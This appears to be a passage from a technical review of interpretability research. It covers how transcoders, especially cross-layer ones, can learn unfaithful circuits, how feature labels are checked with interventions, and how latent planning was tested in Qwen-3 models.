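*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a model whose true mechanism is known. The model outputs the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input. A transcoder trained on random data learned this mechanism. Olah then repeated one data point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this point and produces the whole answer at once. This reduces the training penalty on active features, because one feature is active instead of three.

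The output is correct at the repeated point, so there is no error term to reveal the problem, but a small change to an input does reveal it. Suppose, with invented weights, that the memorizing feature's activation is the sum of the three inputs minus 2, which gives the correct value of 1 at the repeated point. If the first input falls to 0.9, the activation also falls to 0.9, and all three outputs fall with it. In the real model, only the first output changes.

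Olah's proposed fix is to penalize differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the MLP's during training. This removed the memorizing feature in the toy model but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, where each neuron helps represent several features, which blurs the derivatives.

A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP output at every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another program's memory after every step would probably have to use the same algorithm. This constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders because a feature can supply a later layer's output without using what the layers in between computed.

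*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a hand-built network. The network takes four inputs and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second combines them. Georg Lange and colleagues trained a per-layer and a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced every output. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps. Under enough pressure to be sparse, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features, and eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

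The sparsity penalty favors such shortcuts because it grows only slightly when an active feature writes to additional layers. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, so four separate features with one such vector each would incur about twice the penalty of a single feature with all four.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

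The choice of transcoder can change the mechanism that a graph shows. Gemma completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", from the MIT software license, with "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". They had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggests instead that the model memorized the text.

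One reader of the work asked for inputs on which the toy transcoder gives the wrong output, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new situations. Lange replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. Interventions can settle this disagreement. The original network and the lookup table give the same answers on all 16 inputs, but if a researcher erases the result of one comparison between the two layers, the network's answer changes from true to false and the lookup table's stays true.

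Another reader thought the license example might show only that one transcoder missed one feature. Lange and colleagues answered that the training objective causes such misses systematically. They also conceded that nobody knows how Gemma completes the license, so the cross-layer graph could be right and the per-layer features spurious. Their most promising fix was to penalize each decoder vector separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen-3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

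Accuracy scores give limited protection against these problems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how well a substitute matches each MLP's output, from replacement, how well the whole model works with the substitutes in place. Transcoders reconstructed the outputs about as well as sparse versions of the model's own neurons did, but they moved the model's predictions much further from the original. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) found a similar gap when only some layers were replaced. Without a training term to keep the original and substitute layers compatible, internal errors stayed low but the predictions became much worse.

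Close agreement between the replacement model and the original isn't sufficient either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit of a certain kind in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper ruled out poor transcoders as the explanation because the replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. That agreement makes a badly trained transcoder unlikely, but the lookup table in the toy network agreed with the original on 100% of inputs even though it had no second step.

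*Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model designed so that the true units of each MLP are known. The vectors a transcoder learned were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those a sparse autoencoder learned. This is some evidence for choosing transcoders over sparse autoencoders, but it doesn't establish that the circuits found with transcoders are right.

### Missing steps and misread features

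Error terms can hide an intermediate step, but an intervention can still detect it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with Chinese measure words, which stand between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The Qwen-3 graphs had features for the upcoming noun but often none for the specific measure word. The researchers swapped the noun features between sentences. In the largest model they studied, the swap produced the expected measure word 52.2% of the time when later features could respond, and the effect was about half as large when those features were held fixed. The later MLPs must therefore carry part of the effect, even where the transcoders have no feature for the measure word.

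Labels need a different kind of check because a wrong label doesn't change any number in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one addition feature represented sums ending in 5, based on the text that followed it. When they plotted its activity over two-digit additions, they found that it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most subjects can't be checked exhaustively like this, and the researchers expect mistakes to be more common there.

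*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests feature labels on a few new prompts. One Gemma-2-2B feature was active on "is" in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". On other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", usually just before the word "capital", so it seems to prepare the model to say "capital".

They then used the labels to change answers. For each of 49 states, they suppressed the features labeled with that state, its city or its capital, and amplified those labeled Dallas, Texas or Austin. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states with automatic labels, and for 38 with human labels for the Texas features. Random sets with the same number of features at each layer never changed the answer to Austin, and features chosen by their influence in the graph did so for at most 6 states.

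Attention could change in these swap experiments, so the results are stronger evidence than a test that a direct edge passes automatically. But the researchers amplified features by a factor of 20 by default and searched for a better factor when that failed, so the swaps show that the labels pick out features that can control the answer, but not that the edges have the right size. Without a matching run with attention frozen, we also can't tell how much of the effect went through attention.

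A connection can also be real, correctly labeled and useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer without normalization. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. An intervention would confirm that this weight affects the output, but not that it helps. The researchers tested whether weights help by removing individual ones and measuring the average change in the model's loss over a large amount of text. Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" improves the predictions. A test on a single prompt can't show whether a connection improves the model's predictions overall.

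### Planning, tested against conditions set in advance

It helps to decide what would count as failure before looking at a graph. Hanna and Ameisen did this for latent planning, in which a model prepares a future word without writing out a plan. They required the model's internal representation of the word to cause it both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to write a context that fits the word (backward planning).

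Being able to read a future word from a model's activations doesn't meet either condition. In one experiment, researchers trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes worked well for Llama-3 8B, but when the researchers replaced all the activations at the last token with those from a different story, the model switched to that story's animal less than 10% of the time.

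The main task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" follows it. The tests covered 458 nouns and Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All the models usually got "a" right, but only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always produced "a".

The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant". Setting them to zero made "an" less likely on examples the models had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on examples they had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", which the models favor anyway. Changing random features didn't produce the same improvement.

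The researchers held all the other features fixed to test the simpler explanation that the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly. The effects became much weaker, and amplifying the feature hurt as often as it helped. The planned word must therefore act largely through intermediate features, and a direct edge can't automatically confirm that kind of indirect effect. A task with "is" and "are" gave similar results.

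Rhyming couplets met only one of the conditions. The researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and amplified those for another. The two largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while the largest ordinarily rhymes about 60% of the time, so there was forward planning. If the models also planned backward, the words they wrote before the new rhyme should have made it more likely than the original words did. But the steered models were equally likely to produce it after either. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares the rest of the line for its rhyme, so the difference may be due to scale.

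Even under these conditions, some of the researchers' choices could have affected the outcome. They found the steering strengths for the couplets by manual search, and their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many such features. In a Spanish task, choosing between "el" and "la", interventions had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active. This result is ambiguous because the models may not plan in Spanish, or the transcoders may have missed the features that do it.
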